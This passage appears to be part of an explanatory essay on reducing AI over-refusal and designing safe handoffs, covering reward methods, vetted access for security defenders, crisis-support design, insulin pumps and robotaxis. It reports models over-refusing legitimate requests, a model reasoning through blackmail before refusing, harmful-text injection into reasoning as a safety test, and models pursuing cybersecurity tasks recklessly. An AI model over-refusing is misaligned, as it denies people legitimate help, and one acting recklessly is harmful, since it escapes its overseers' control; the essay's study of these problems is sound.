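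*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. The method steers the trained model towards explanations and safe alternatives. A different Yuan and colleagues, who wrote the prompt about strangling Christmas lights, tried other fixes that need no retraining, such as telling models to ignore the alarming word or rephrasing the request. Four Llama models then answered more of the safe prompts, but the researchers warn that the changes may also weaken the models' safeguards.

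### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspect that models over-refuse because their reasoning avoids harmful interpretations, so they never work out whether an ambiguous request is dangerous. For harmful prompts, their method rewards harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and separately rewards a safe final answer. For harmless prompts, it rewards a helpful answer.

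Their first attempt gave the whole response one combined reward, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful and answers to harmless prompts got worse. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to its own part of the response and stopped updating the model on responses whose answers gave it nothing more to learn.

They measured helpfulness as the share of alarming but legitimate prompts the model answered, and safety as the share of attacks it resisted. Their small model scored 0.930 on a combination of the two, compared with 0.892 for the same model trained only on the safety and helpfulness of its answers. A previous model more than four times its size scored 0.909.

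The combined score is a quadratic mean, which gives lopsided models relatively high scores. A model that refused everything would resist every attack and answer no legitimate prompts, but still score 0.71. A score of 0.93 could mean 93% on both measures, or 100% on one and 85% on the other. Developers who want to reduce over-refusal should judge the two rates separately.

The evidence on safety alone is clearer. When the researchers inserted harmful text at the start of the model's reasoning, its answers averaged 0.90 for safety on one set of prompts and 0.82 on another, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for the version with the ordinary reward.

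The method can be dangerous if people can read the model's reasoning. In one example, the model works through how to blackmail somebody before it refuses to help. Anyone who reads that may get what they wanted despite the refusal, so a developer would have to keep the reasoning hidden.

### Verified access for defenders

No reward can teach a model to distinguish an attacker from a defender if both send the same text. The model needs information from outside the conversation, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programs for vetted security professionals provide.

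Suppose 1,000 people want help analyzing a piece of malware, and ten of them are attackers. Answering an attacker adds 50 units of harm, and refusing a defender adds 0.2. Answering everyone causes 500 units of harm, and refusing everyone causes 198. If vetting approves 800 of the 990 defenders and one of the ten attackers, and the model answers only the people approved, total harm falls to 88 units, with 50 from the approved attacker and 38 from the 190 refused defenders. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how imperfect vetting can still reduce harm.

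The cyber-defense refusals show that defenders need to get verified before an attack starts. Large security companies will probably enroll early, but a small hospital may never have heard of the verification program. A developer could reach such places by letting a national cybersecurity agency vouch for them. The developer's models should also answer ordinary questions about securing a server without requiring verification.

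### Staying with a person in distress

Someone thinking about suicide can't wait for verification, so the model has to respond well to whoever is there. The clinicians' guide that reduced faults in earlier tests is a good basis for these responses.

People rarely call the number a chatbot gives them, so the model should treat a referral as unfinished until the person has reached someone. It could ask whether they feel able to call, keep talking while they decide, and suggest a text service or a friend if they don't want to phone. This is a reasonable design, but no trial seems to have tested whether it gets more people to a human helper.

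To train for this, a developer could reward the model when users who agree to a follow-up feel safer the next day and have spoken to somebody. The developer should not reward longer conversations, because that could encourage the kind of months-long conversation that has preceded some deaths.

### Insulin pumps that interrupt less

Insulin pumps are a tested example of a redesign. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much can make glucose dangerously low, and too little lets it rise, which damages the body over time. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor measures glucose and the pump adjusts the insulin automatically, but the patient still has to enter information about meals.

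Early automated insulin delivery systems often switched to manual mode, returning control to the patient. The glucose sensor usually keeps recording after the switch, so researchers can measure the share of the day that glucose stays in the target range, whether the system or the patient is in control. Few other fields have such a direct measure of what happens after a handoff.

Patients' glucose control improved even with an early automated pump, the Medtronic 670G. In a before-and-after study, time in the target glucose range rose from 69% to 74% for adults and from 60% to 67% for adolescents, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. The time adults spent with low glucose fell from 6.4% to 3.4%. Returning these patients to manual control needlessly probably made their glucose control worse.

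The successor to the 670G lets users adjust the glucose target and gives correction doses automatically. In FLAIR, a randomized crossover trial, adolescents and young adults used both systems in turn. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, reports that with the successor they spent more time in range and a similar amount of time with low glucose, the most immediate danger. They also got fewer alerts, which made the pump less disruptive.

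FLAIR can't show how much of the benefit came from fewer interruptions, since the correction doses would also have lowered high glucose. But users of the newer pump do seem to leave it in automatic mode. In *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents*, 83 young people used that mode 96% of the time after three months and 93% after six. Their time in range rose from 67% in manual mode to 77% at three months and 76% at six. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* found a similar rise among 111 users. It lasted for two years, though only 46 of them had completed the full period. Neither study had a control group.

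Time in automatic mode would be a poor target by itself. *Closed-loop systems* lists randomized trials of another system, CamAPS FX. In one, participants used the automatic mode 71% of the time and gained 10.8 percentage points of time in range over the comparison group. In another, older adults used it 97% of the time and gained 8.6 points. The older adults had started with much better control, so they had less room to improve. A company trying only to maximize time in automatic mode could also make its pump slower to hand over control when the sensor fails.

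The next step may be to remove the routine handoffs. *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* (Booijink, de Haan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 20 adolescents to test a system that needs no input from the user. If such systems become common, patients will get less practice at controlling their glucose by hand and could find a breakdown harder to manage. Bainbridge saw the same problem in automated factories.

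### How the correction can go wrong

Outside medicine, developers rarely observe the harm that follows a handoff, such as harm to a patient in a delayed ambulance. If a robotaxi company enters zero for that harm, which is usually a bad estimate, it brings back much of the simple reward's fault.

The company may not need a precise estimate of harm to other people. In the taxi example, the penalty for stopping in the lane is 2 units before counting that harm, which equals the total penalty for pulling over. Any harm to others therefore makes pulling over the better choice. Developers can train with low and high estimates and collect better data where the best action differs between them.

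Training can also go wrong if simulated people perform better than real ones. Suppose the simulated driver crashes in 2% of takeovers and real drivers crash in 5%, while the software would crash in 3% of the same situations. The software learns to hand over, which causes 20 more crashes per 1,000 situations than if it had kept control. Training can make such errors worse, because the software searches for situations in which handing over scores well, including some where the simulated driver is unrealistically good. Developers should therefore include slow and confused drivers in the simulation and compare the results with real takeovers before release.

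The opposite mistake is to penalize caution too heavily. Suppose that a developer, under pressure over blocked streets, triples the penalties for delay and harm to others. When the taxi's sensors fail, stopping in the lane now carries an inflated penalty of 13 units, while driving on still carries 10, so the taxi drives on even though it can't detect what is in front of it. Waymo took a risk of this kind, though probably a much smaller one, when it made its cars cross dark intersections more decisively. Language models can also continue when they should stop. Anthropic found in September 2026 that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly in cybersecurity tests.

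One protection is to set limits that no reward can override. A car should never move when it can't tell whether a person is under it, however many drivers are waiting behind it. The car would then use the reward to choose only among the remaining actions.

Developers also need to expect their own safety record to get slightly worse. When the taxi learns to pull over instead of stopping in the lane, the harm under its control rises from 0 to 0.5 units, while total harm falls from 5 to 2. A manager who checks only the first figure will conclude that the taxi became more dangerous and reverse the update.
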